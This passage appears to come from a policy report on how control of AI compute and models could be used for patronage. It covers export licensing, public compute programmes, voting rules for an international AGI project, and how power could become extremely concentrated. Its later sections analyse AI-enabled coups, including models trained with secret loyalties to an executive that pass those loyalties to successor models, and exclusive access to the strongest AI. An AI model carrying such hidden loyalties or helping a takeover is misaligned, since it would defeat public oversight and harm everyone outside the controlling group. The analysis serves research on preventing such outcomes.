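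Even if an exchange were proven, the money would be a private gain from controlling the chips, closer to a bribe than to patronage in the selectorate model, which holds a coalition together. Tahnoon has no vote in American elections, and Trump did not need his support to stay in office. The money could fund patronage later if Trump spent it on supporters.

Emails, drafts of the July rule and sworn testimony could show which explanation is right, and a Democratic lawmaker has raised the possibility of subpoenas. If G42 does not become an American company by the April 2027 deadline and BIS extends its approval without a serious security review, the ordinary-policy explanation will become less convincing. Strict enforcement would be some evidence in the administration's favour.

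### Controls on models

The government also influences who gets finished AI models, which matter more than chips to people who want to use AI rather than build it. Companies make many of these decisions themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

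Anthropic named 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had wide discretion over the list, and two partners, Amazon and Google, had invested in Anthropic. But these companies run software that billions of people use, so choosing them fitted the security purpose. Anthropic is not reported to have asked for support in return. The choice still gave large companies an early advantage over smaller ones that also had flaws to fix.

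McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Mythos changed attitudes in Washington. The administration had opposed AI regulation, but in June 2026 it issued an executive order calling for a voluntary system in which companies would let the government examine their strongest models before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Later that month, the government showed that it could block a model anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday, June 12, BIS had sent the company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter restricted access by foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not easily check every user's nationality, and some of its own staff were presumably foreign, so it took the model offline for everyone.

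The apparent reason was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safety limits. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the administration about the problem. Amazon sells its own AI models but also profits from Anthropic's success, and McGuire said he did not know Jassy's motive. McGuire accepted that powerful models need regulation but criticised the government for improvising. He noted that the letter shut out Canadians while loopholes still let chips reach China.

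Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government's action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the supposedly voluntary system works as a licensing system in practice.

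The security explanation for these restrictions is plausible. If the administration had wanted only to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, it would have had little reason to slow OpenAI's release as well. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but Anthropic's model was already public when officials became alarmed. Nobody has identified a supporter who received special access because of the restrictions, so the restrictions do not meet the test for a reward.

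A biased decision would be hard to detect, however. BIS did not publish its letter to Anthropic, and McGuire said that the government's standards for evaluating models were apparently classified. Without access to those standards, a company cannot show that officials held it to a stricter standard than its competitors. Officials could also give a supporter quick approval without any public sign of a favour.

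### Dario Amodei's allegation about donations

Months before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive had accused the government of favouring donors. The accusation arose from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

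Dario Amodei then wrote to his staff that one real reason for the administration's hostility was that Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had donated a lot. The Information published the leaked message in March. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund that supports Trump. Amodei's other reasons included Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its refusal to praise Trump.

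The Pentagon said that it needed to use AI for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations to support. OpenAI said that its agreement included protections against the same uses that worried Anthropic, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every AI company.

On March 5, Amodei apologised for the message's tone in a statement called *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said that he had written the message within hours of the announcements, on a difficult day, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not specifically address the claim about donations. The apology makes the message weaker evidence of what he believes, and he had never offered proof that the donations influenced anyone.

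Brockman did donate and OpenAI did reach an agreement, but Amodei inferred the link between them. The public argument over contract terms explains the government's hostility to Anthropic at least as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had both a president who had donated and terms that the Pentagon accepted. A company that donated heavily but refused the Pentagon's terms would be a better test.

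Anthropic is not among the eight American companies that BIS approved in the UAE, but this may not be further evidence of political punishment. Its main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, are both on the list, and Anthropic may never have asked to be included.

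## Publicly shared computing and proposals for a single AI project

Public computing programmes are more open than export licensing, where officials rarely publish who got a licence or why. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union's EuroHPC and the IndiaAI Mission all publish rules for applicants and at least some information about their awards.

| | NAIRR | EuroHPC | IndiaAI Mission |
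|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 1,360 recent Nvidia chips at government-funded centres, plus older chips and company donations | A share of the time on 11 supercomputers | 38,231 GPUs in March 2026 |
| Who may apply | Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the United States | Researchers from universities, public bodies and industry in the EU and associated countries | Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government bodies |
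| Who decides | At least two reviewers, then a matching committee | Expert panels for large requests | Nobody below 5,000 GPU hours, a committee above that |
| Main room for discretion | Matching projects to machines, and partnerships with companies | A "small percentage" for strategic projects and emergencies | Large requests, and the choice of companies to build major models |
| What the public can see | Project leaders and their allocations | Board decisions | A register of users, GPUs and subsidies |

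### NAIRR and its company partners

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power from government-funded centres and private companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024 and reports that it has since supported more than 800 research projects and involved over 25 private partners. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) reports that it will receive $35 million over five years to help turn the pilot into a permanent service.

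*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five government-funded machines with a total of 1,360 chips from Nvidia's H100 generation. Google owns thousands of times as much computing power as these machines combined, and NAIRR shares some of them with other programmes. Company donations are also modest by industry standards. According to NSF, the cloud provider Voltage Park promised a million H100 hours, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year.

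Applicants submit proposals of up to three pages. At least two reviewers judge whether each proposal fits the programme's research priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the amount it requests. Dahan and colleagues do not mention any share reserved for strategic projects.

Favouritism could enter most easily after the reviewers have finished, when a committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies computing power matches the chosen projects to machines. The committee can also change how much computing power each project gets. A company could use its seat to steer capacity towards researchers whose work suits it, or away from its critics. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from private partners. This protects a company's critics, but they can't then use donated chips and models.

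NAIRR also offers "deep partnerships", in which companies work closely with selected projects on terms that vary by company. NAIRR has a reason to keep its donors happy because they can leave. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

NAIRR's website lists each project's leader and describes the allocation. An auditor would also need the reviewers' scores, the amounts applicants originally requested and the rejected proposals to detect a pattern of favours.

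### EuroHPC's strategic exception

EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them, and the EU controls only part of the computing time on each. On the earlier machines, its share is 35% to 50% of total capacity, according to PRACE, a European supercomputing partnership. EuroHPC sets aside up to 25% of the EU's share for AI in science (EuroHPC JU, 2025), so AI researchers can get at most about 9% to 12.5% of such a machine through this route. Public authorities and companies can apply as well as academics (EuroHPC JU, *Access to EuroHPC Systems*).

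EuroHPC has a fast lane for medium-sized AI projects that serves eligible users in the order they apply. This leaves officials little room to favour particular applicants, although someone with advance notice of new capacity could apply before others. A panel of experts evaluates larger requests.

The governing board has more freedom under EuroHPC JU's (2021) policy, because it can grant a small percentage of computing time without an open call, for strategic European initiatives or in a crisis. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (EuroHPC JU, 2024) gave time on strategic grounds to Destination Earth, an EU project that is building a detailed digital model of the planet. EuroHPC JU published a similar decision for 2027 and 2028 in October 2026.

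Destination Earth is a public project with a scientific purpose, so these awards look like policy rather than patronage. But "strategic" can be interpreted broadly, and a government that wanted chips for a favoured national company would probably try to use this exception. Other governments on the board would have to agree, which makes a secret favour difficult, but they might do so in return for support for their own projects.

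### India's large awards

The IndiaAI Mission has much more AI hardware than NAIRR. It had gathered 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to Lokmat Times (2026), and it charges users about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per GPU hour. Elets eGov (2026) reports that India plans to add another 20,000 GPUs.

IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours, enough to run about seven chips for a month. A committee called PMEC decides on larger requests and publishes the approved users each month. Automatic approval prevents favouritism in small awards, but an applicant could try to avoid the committee by splitting a large request into several small ones.

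IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, has columns for each applicant's name, organisation, GPUs and subsidy. It lists total subsidies of about 13.3 billion rupees. Outsiders can use the register to compare awards with political donations or family connections.

The largest awards leave the most room for favouritism. The start-up Sarvam obtained 4,096 H100 chips to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), with a subsidy of 987 million rupees, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*. Renting that many chips would cost about $84 million a year at March 2026 prices. Outlook Business put the IndiaAI Mission's total subsidies at the time at about 1.12 billion rupees, so Sarvam's award equalled nearly 90% of the total.

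Total subsidies have since grown almost twelvefold, so Sarvam's original award is now a much smaller share. Its size also has a technical reason, because training a foundation model takes thousands of chips and most research does not. But the Indian government had to decide which companies would get the chips to train one, and it chose 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB, its press office. A minister who wanted to reward a business ally would gain far more by influencing that choice than by interfering with ordinary requests.

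Government bodies account for 78 of the 190 projects that India had approved by March 2026, compared with 46 for start-ups and small businesses. These figures count projects rather than chips, so they do not show who received most of the computing power. Business Standard reports that questions remain over how India should share its scarce high-end chips.

### The case for one project, and the case against

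Public programmes control only a tiny part of the world's AI compute, but some proposals would put most of the compute for advanced AI under one authority. They call for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the US government merged the leading American developers or shut down all but one.

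The main attraction of a single project is that companies would no longer race each other. A developer that fears losing its lead may cut back on safety testing, while a single project could take its time. Combining the companies' chips might also put the United States further ahead of China, and a larger lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage of development. A single project could also have the government's best security, and there would be fewer places to steal a model from.

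Davidson and Hadshar think each of these benefits is uncertain. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without a merger, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's products and want to look responsible. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. A merged project could also waste its extra compute. One reader of the essay argued that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might progress more slowly than a well-run one, and Davidson and Hadshar agreed that a merger might not speed up development.

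Davidson and Hadshar's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives the public access to those models. A single project would not face that commercial pressure and would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they stress that they could easily be wrong.

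Whether a single project is preferable depends largely on which danger seems greater. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept their account of power concentration and still favour one project, provided it would be more careful.

Others argue that rising costs will force developers to merge anyway. Davidson and Hadshar reply that high costs mean fewer projects but not necessarily just one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market and both profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

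If every Western developer joined one project, its leader could also keep researchers' support with smaller rewards, because those who wanted large amounts of compute would have no comparable Western employer to go to. Davidson and Hadshar do not discuss this effect, but it means that the warning by Sastry and colleagues about central control of compute applies especially strongly to a single project.

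### Making a central project harder to seize

Davidson and Hadshar also worry that a single project would make a coup easier. The people who ran it could keep the strongest AI to themselves. They could also train it to have *secret loyalties* (hidden biases towards their own interests), which fewer outside experts would be able to discover.

One suggestion is to limit the project to training the basic models and testing their safety, then sharing models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in media companies, and require it to tell outsiders what its systems can do.

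These limits would make it harder to turn the project's compute into political influence. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt the limits would last, because a powerful project might ignore them. Competing companies have to sell access to survive, whereas a single project would sell it only while its rules required it and somebody could enforce them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan by the philosopher William MacAskill, relies more on physical and technical barriers. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated. The models' instructions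 would have to prevent loyalty to any one country or person.

Such barriers are better suited to stopping an open takeover than a quiet diversion of compute. Suppose one country's officials secretly gave 3% of the chips to a favoured company. Another founding country could use its kill switch, but that would shut down a data centre it also needed. Encryption would not help either if the company used a model that the founders had already agreed to unlock. The kill switch could even encourage patronage, since a country might demand extra compute in return for not using it.

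### How Intelsat shared out votes

MacAskill and Hadshar model their international project on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964, although the country had the technology to build a system alone. Member countries invested money, paid for the capacity they used and shared the returns. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969.

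The AI equivalent would be an international body that sets the rules and pays private companies to develop AGI. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar was sceptical of a single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project and preferred an Intelsat-style body that would hire several competing developers. MacAskill's plan allows for "one or more" companies. Hiring only one would remove much of the protection that competition provides.

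Intelsat gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment, which reflected its expected use of the system. The founding treaty gave the United States 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each (reprinted in UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but this is probably a mistake, since the treaty's figures add up to 100 only if the American share is 61.

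New members could hold no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

The committee that ran Intelsat tried to reach unanimous decisions and usually did. When it could not, a simple majority decided most matters, so the United States could outvote everyone else combined. However, a meeting was valid only if other members holding a total of at least 8.5 votes attended.

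Decisions on fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the price of satellite capacity, required the support of the United States plus 12.5 votes from other members. Britain and France together could supply those votes, but Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. If members could not agree within 60 days, some decisions required only 8.5 additional votes.

Sharing out satellite capacity was not one of the fourteen matters, so the United States could have outvoted its allies on the decision most like allocating compute. However, the committee had to meet members' requests as far as feasible and give due consideration to their investment shares. It also charged a standard rate for each unit of capacity, which the United States could not set alone.

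A permanent agreement replaced these arrangements in 1973. Its voting rules, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces on its website as *Article IX*, barred any board member from casting more than 40% of the votes, however much capacity its country used. The board divided any excess equally among the other members. An important decision needed either four members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the members regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of about 20, 17 members could overrule the United States.

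### The price of a vote

Suppose four countries share an AI project. Country A has 52 votes, B has 18, and C and D have 15 each. They divide 1,000 units of compute a month in proportion to their votes, but can change the division by voting. Country A wants more for its own companies, and can take 40 units from each country that votes against it. Each of the others will vote with A in return for 10 units on top of its normal share.

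| Voting rule | Allies A needs | Units taken from opponents | Units paid to allies | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Simple majority, no country above 40 votes | One | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Two-thirds majority | One | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Two-thirds majority, no country above 40 votes | Two | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Unanimity | Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a simple majority, A can allocate the compute alone. Under a two-thirds majority, it needs about 67 votes, so it has to win over one other country. The 40-vote cap takes 12 votes from A and gives 4 to each of the other countries, which leaves B with 22 and C and D with 19 each. A and B together would then have only 62 votes, so A would need two allies for a two-thirds majority. With the cap and a simple majority, the other three could change the division of compute without A, because they would have 60 votes.

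Requiring more votes protects the smaller countries, but it gives A a reason to offer them compute in exchange for their support. When A needs two allies, it gives them half of the compute it takes from its opponent. The two allies are better off than under the agreed division, so they have little reason to complain, and the remaining country does not have enough votes to stop them. In the selectorate model's terms, A has assembled a winning coalition and is rewarding it with private goods.

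The price of 10 units is an assumption. If A needs just one ally, B, C and D may undercut each other, and the price could fall close to zero. If A needs a particular country's vote, that country could demand nearly all of A's gain. In this example, requiring unanimity makes taking compute unprofitable, but it also lets any country block a useful change until the others pay it to agree.

### Votes in the plan for an AI project

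MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity and a proportional share of the votes. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for all countries that follow the project's rules on training advanced AI and offers the remaining 23% to new members. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote.

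Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide alone. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks it would otherwise refuse to join. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include hiring developers, setting limits on the models' instructions, and deciding when to release a model. Allocating compute is not on the list, so the United States could apparently do that alone, as in the first row of the table. Its allies could delay a model's release but could not stop American officials from giving most of the chips to one favoured team.

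The United States could have to give allies a lot for their votes on major decisions. If the two-thirds threshold applies to all shares, it would need about 14.7% more, and the other founders together hold only 15%. Without help from newer members, it would need nearly all eight of them, and almost any of them could demand compute for its vote. A larger group of voting members would weaken each country's bargaining position.

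The result changes if only shares with voting rights count. If companies buy the whole 23% on offer, the voting shares add up to 77%, and the American 52% is 67.5% of that, slightly more than two-thirds. The United States could then make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty omits that condition. He presumably did not intend the gap, since he describes the American share as 52% of the votes.

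Allies would have some power besides their votes. The United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chipmakers currently cannot replace. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold those machines if American officials diverted the project's compute. It could also use that threat to get a larger share of the compute for itself.

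Timing may be the weakest part of the comparison with Intelsat. The United States accepted less control in 1973 in part because it had promised its allies a new agreement in return for a quick start. MacAskill's draft treaty similarly calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But extra satellite capacity in the 1960s gave a country little extra bargaining power in later negotiations. A country that used its early majority to take most of an AGI project's compute might gain such a large economic and military advantage that it no longer needed its allies' agreement.

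## How rewarding supporters could lead to extreme concentration of power

A controller who gives a few allies extra chips is still far from having power that nobody can contest or reverse. She would reach that point only if each gain made the next one easier. Her control of compute would win her supporters, who would help her weaken the boards, courts or legislatures that limit her. With fewer limits, she could acquire more compute and repeat the process until nobody was strong enough to remove her.

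Rulers have done much of this with other resources, but there is no known case of anyone doing it with compute.

| Step | Historical precedent | What remains conjecture for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute buys support | Autocrats have bought loyalty with cars, military budgets and oil money | Whether people with political influence want chips enough |
| Supporters weaken checks | Elected leaders have filled courts and legislatures with loyalists | Whether supporters won with compute would go that far |
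| Weaker checks bring more compute | Small ruling elites have taken an outsized share of their countries' wealth | Whether chipmakers, lenders and foreign governments would supply the chips |
| Nobody can reverse the result | Some autocracies have lasted for decades, but none has proved permanent | Whether AI could prevent the events that usually end them |

If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, a controller would have a one-in-sixteen chance of completing them all. The true odds are unknown, and some leaders could skip the early steps. For example, a president who already controls the courts could go straight to acquiring compute.

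### How far the precedents go

There is good evidence that autocrats buy support, and *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reviews much of it. The example closest to compute comes from the Soviet Union, where cars were scarce and the state decided who got them. Lazarev and Gregory found strong signs in archival records that the state gave cars to mid-level officials mainly to buy their political loyalty. Generous military budgets also seem to buy support, since coups are more common in countries that spend a small share of their income on the armed forces.

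There is much less evidence for compute. Nobody has shown that a leader at Google traded chips for personal support, or that the UAE got access to American chips because of the payment to Trump's family.

Supporters can help a leader weaken the checks on her power. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson calls Venezuela the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Leaders who weaken checks this way fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to give themselves more power.

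A milder form of this can happen in a company. Tesla's investors legally weakened a check on Elon Musk when they voted to send suits like the one over its chips to Texas courts. There is no sign that anyone gave them compute in exchange for their votes.

Political power has often brought wealth, too. Egorov and Sonin describe small elites that use law or force to protect their monopolies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that a leading AI developer could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. But a chief executive who had silenced her board would still need money and electricity, and would still have to wait for chips from Nvidia. A head of state would have more options, such as merging the country's developers into a single project.

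The least certain step is making the position permanent. Autocrats have always lost power eventually, because they died, their allies deserted them or people rose up. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could help a ruler deal with disloyal allies and uprisings, and could keep pursuing her goals far into the future.

Elections and court cases might also come too late to stop a leader whose power is growing quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can do research will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A leader's power could grow that fast too, while elections and court cases would mostly keep their usual timetables.

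### Seizing power with loyal AI

Davidson and colleagues think a small group, or even one person, could eventually take over a country without winning many people's support. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. When they published their report in April 2025, many researchers and company leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

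An AI system has a *singular loyalty* if it obeys one person or a small group above everyone else. A leader who orders an illegal act today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse. Robots and software that always obeyed her would remove that obstacle. A head of state might not have to hide this loyalty, since she could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief.

She would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small forces can succeed because other soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and side with whoever seems to be winning. Davidson said on AXRP that control of 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

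The head of an AI company has no legal right to command an army, so she would have to rely on secret loyalties in the AI she sold to it. She might order the AI systems that do her company's research to build a secret loyalty to her into the next model. That model could build the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy one.

Companies have taken part in coups before, most famously when an American fruit company helped arrange a coup in a poor country. But Davidson sees serious technical obstacles to this plan. Someone might discover the hidden loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model with better tools. The armed forces would also use many specialised AI systems to run different equipment, and military contractors might notice flaws in the designs.

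*Exclusive access* means that only one person or a small group can use the strongest AI. Companies can have good reasons to restrict access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but a chief executive may be able to exempt herself from the limits. If AI had also replaced most of her researchers, few other people would need to use the strongest models or would know how capable they were.

Compute determines how many copies of a model someone can run. Davidson and colleagues point out that senior executives influence how a company allocates compute and could direct more of it to their own projects. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030, about 20 times what Google owns now. If AI used computation as efficiently as a human brain, those chips could run between one million and ten billion copies at human speed, depending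 on which estimate of the brain's computation is used.

An executive who diverted 1% of that capacity would have the equivalent of 10,000 to 100 million experts working around the clock. She could not also use those chips to reward her allies. As AI becomes more capable, she would give up more AI labor with each chip hour she gave away.

### When AI replaces supporters

AI could also reduce the number of allies a leader needs. In the worked example, a leader with 10,000 units of compute gave away 540 to keep 50 supporters. Suppose AI systems took over most of the work of her officials, officers and staff, so that she needed only five supporters. She would still have to give each of them 10.8 units, but that would total only 54, leaving her with 9,946.

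This saves her only 486 units compared with a coalition of 50. The greater advantage is that fewer people can betray her, since a single defection brings her down in the model. Suppose each supporter had a 1% chance each year of turning against her for reasons unrelated to pay, such as conscience. The chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 39% with 50 supporters and about 5% with five.

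The leader can keep all five supporters for 54 units only if each is easy to replace. But one of them might be the only engineer who understands how to keep the AI systems loyal, and any challenger would need that engineer too. With such a small coalition, the challenger's promise to the engineer would be worth 1,961 units. To match it, the leader would have to give her supporters about 2,004 units in total, nearly four times what she gave 50 replaceable supporters. Automation could give the few remaining insiders far more bargaining power than any ordinary supporter had before.

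At zero supporters, the formula gives a cost of zero, but the contest no longer makes sense because nobody is left whose defection could remove the leader. She would depend on her AI systems continuing to obey her, the machines continuing to run, and no stronger force attacking from outside. If 20 engineers could still shut down the power supply, she would have to keep them on her side, whatever her formal powers. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI could eventually replace even the closest allies who helped a leader seize power.

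The AI that makes compute so valuable could also make it unnecessary to buy loyalty. Rewards probably matter most during the transition to automation, while a leader still needs directors to approve her plans, engineers to build the systems and officers to stand aside. She might not need a lasting network of supporters if a few favours could secure the board vote or military contract that let her automate everything else.

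### Why allies might not trust a promise of compute

Allies who can foresee their own replacement have good reason to doubt a leader's promise to give them chips after winning. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a similar problem, in which a leader needs military captains to defeat rivals but is tempted not to pay them once she is in power. If each captain deals with her separately and cannot see how she treats the others, she can credibly promise to pay only a limited number of them.

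Myerson's solution is a court, a group of supporters who meet regularly and learn of any broken promise. If the leader cheats one of them, they can all stop supporting her. This constraint benefits her because it lets her recruit a larger force.

The court can restrain the leader only while she expects more challengers. Myerson's formulas imply that if she will never face another challenger, she gains most by paying nobody, with or without a court, because she no longer needs the captains who could desert her.

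A simplified example shows how AI could remove a leader's reason to reward her supporters. Suppose she would lose 9,000 units of compute if she lost power, and each supporter raises her chance of surviving a challenge by half a percentage point. If a challenge is certain, each supporter is worth 45 units to her, so she has a reason to give each one the promised 10.8 units. If AI-controlled forces cut the chance of a challenge to 10%, each supporter is worth only 4.5 units, and she gains by breaking her promise.

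Supporters who expected her to replace them before paying would demand more. If they thought the chance of this was 50%, she would have to promise each of them 21.6 units to make the offer worth 10.8. If they thought it was 95%, she would have to promise 216 units each, or 10,800 for a coalition of 50, which is more than the whole pool. Supporters would have the same reason to distrust a challenger with the same AI, so they might not gain by joining him either. They would have more reason to preserve the checks that protect them from both.

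The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a similar idea to explain why some elites gave ordinary people the vote. As Egorov and Sonin recount, a rich elite that fears revolt can promise to share its wealth, but poor people know it may stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise credible because they then have a say in later decisions.

Neither theory was designed for compute, so applying them to it is an inference. Allies who understood the problem would probably ask for something the leader could not easily take back. An investor might want voting shares, a general might want command of separate forces, and a research director might want to own chips in a data centre that somebody else runs. Each concession would leave another person with some independent power, which would make extreme concentration harder.

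Leaders have reasons to refuse such demands. Egorov and Sonin explain that a dictator may refuse to share even some power, although sharing it would benefit her, because she fears it would eventually lead to her removal. Wealthy allies may prefer a weak leader to a strong one, who could stop their costly disputes but might also take their property.

Allies might still help a leader concentrate power even if they distrust her. A leader with enough money could pay them in advance, so they would not have to trust her. Allies might also underestimate how quickly AI will replace them, or each might expect to be among the few she keeps. Even allies who saw the danger would need to act together to stop her while she still depended on them.

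### Routes that need no favours

Autocrats have always used more than rewards to stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) discusses research that divides their methods into winning people over with benefits, repressing them, and persuading them that the regime deserves to rule. AI could make surveillance and propaganda cheaper, so a leader might spend less on rewards even before she could replace her supporters.

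*Polarization by Design* (2025) mathematically models how elites change what the public wants. As persuasion becomes cheaper, a single dominant elite divides public opinion more quickly. An elite that alternates in power with a rival has to be more careful, because a divided public gives it flexibility but is also easy for the rival to win back. The model suggests that political competition affects how leaders use persuasive AI, but it does not measure how persuasive AI is.

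People could also lose power without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes companies that replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments that automate offices and armies to save money and keep up with other countries. Each decision might be sensible by itself, but together these decisions would remove the reasons states need their people.

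Taxes are one of those reasons, as in the argument about an intelligence curse, and military service is another. A government that recruits soldiers from the population risks a revolt if it harms that population too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, people might struggle to understand their rights or defend them in court.

*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that attempts to fix one of these problems could make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money with people who had lost their jobs. Those people would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

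Such a process might not produce a ruler. If AI systems made most important decisions and nobody could effectively direct them, most people would lose power without any person or small group gaining it. That outcome might fall outside Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, and preventing favouritism in allocating compute would do little to stop it.

Gradual automation could still help a would-be autocrat, who would have far fewer people to win over once the government had replaced its soldiers and officials to save money. This route to absolute power may be more plausible than one that relies on rewarding supporters from the start, but it is hard to test because no state has automated itself to nearly that extent.

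### Competitors and cheaper models

A controller's plans could fail because other people also have compute. Competitors can offer similar models, or try to hire away her supporters, which means she has to offer them more to keep them loyal.

AI models also become cheaper to match over time. Davidson and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard was falling by a factor of three each year. If a leading model cost $100 million to train, an equally good one would cost about $11 million two years later, assuming the same compute prices. Less wealthy groups could therefore often match a leading model after one or two years, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download.

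The number of developers had been growing too. Davidson and colleagues found that one database of the most expensive models included only four groups from 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty afterward. But they expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because the cost of frontier training was rising about 2.5-fold each year and governments may merge projects for security reasons.

A delay of one or two years might also matter much more. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years would at recent rates. A four-month lag could then leave a competitor as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

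The spread of AI to more developers is a documented trend, so competitors provide real protection for now. That protection could disappear quickly if the forecast of a sudden acceleration is right. Competitors provide less protection against a head of state, who may be able to regulate, merge or take over every developer in the country.

### The cost of choosing loyal people

Patronage can also weaken the person who relies on it. Egorov and Sonin explain that a capable subordinate is better at recognising threats to a leader, but also at recognising when the leader is weak enough to betray. A leader who fears betrayal may therefore appoint loyal but less capable people and then receive poor advice.

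Research on China supports parts of this theory. Bai and Zhou found that Mao's purges during the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite, and that mediocre people replaced them. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that leaders favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when they worried more about threats at home than abroad.

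But the trade-off is not inevitable. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the Chinese Communist Party avoided it after Mao by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within, although other research found considerable nepotism at the very top.

An AI company that favoured loyalty over ability would probably fall behind quickly, because competitors could release better models within months. A government with no close rival could tolerate the resulting waste for longer.

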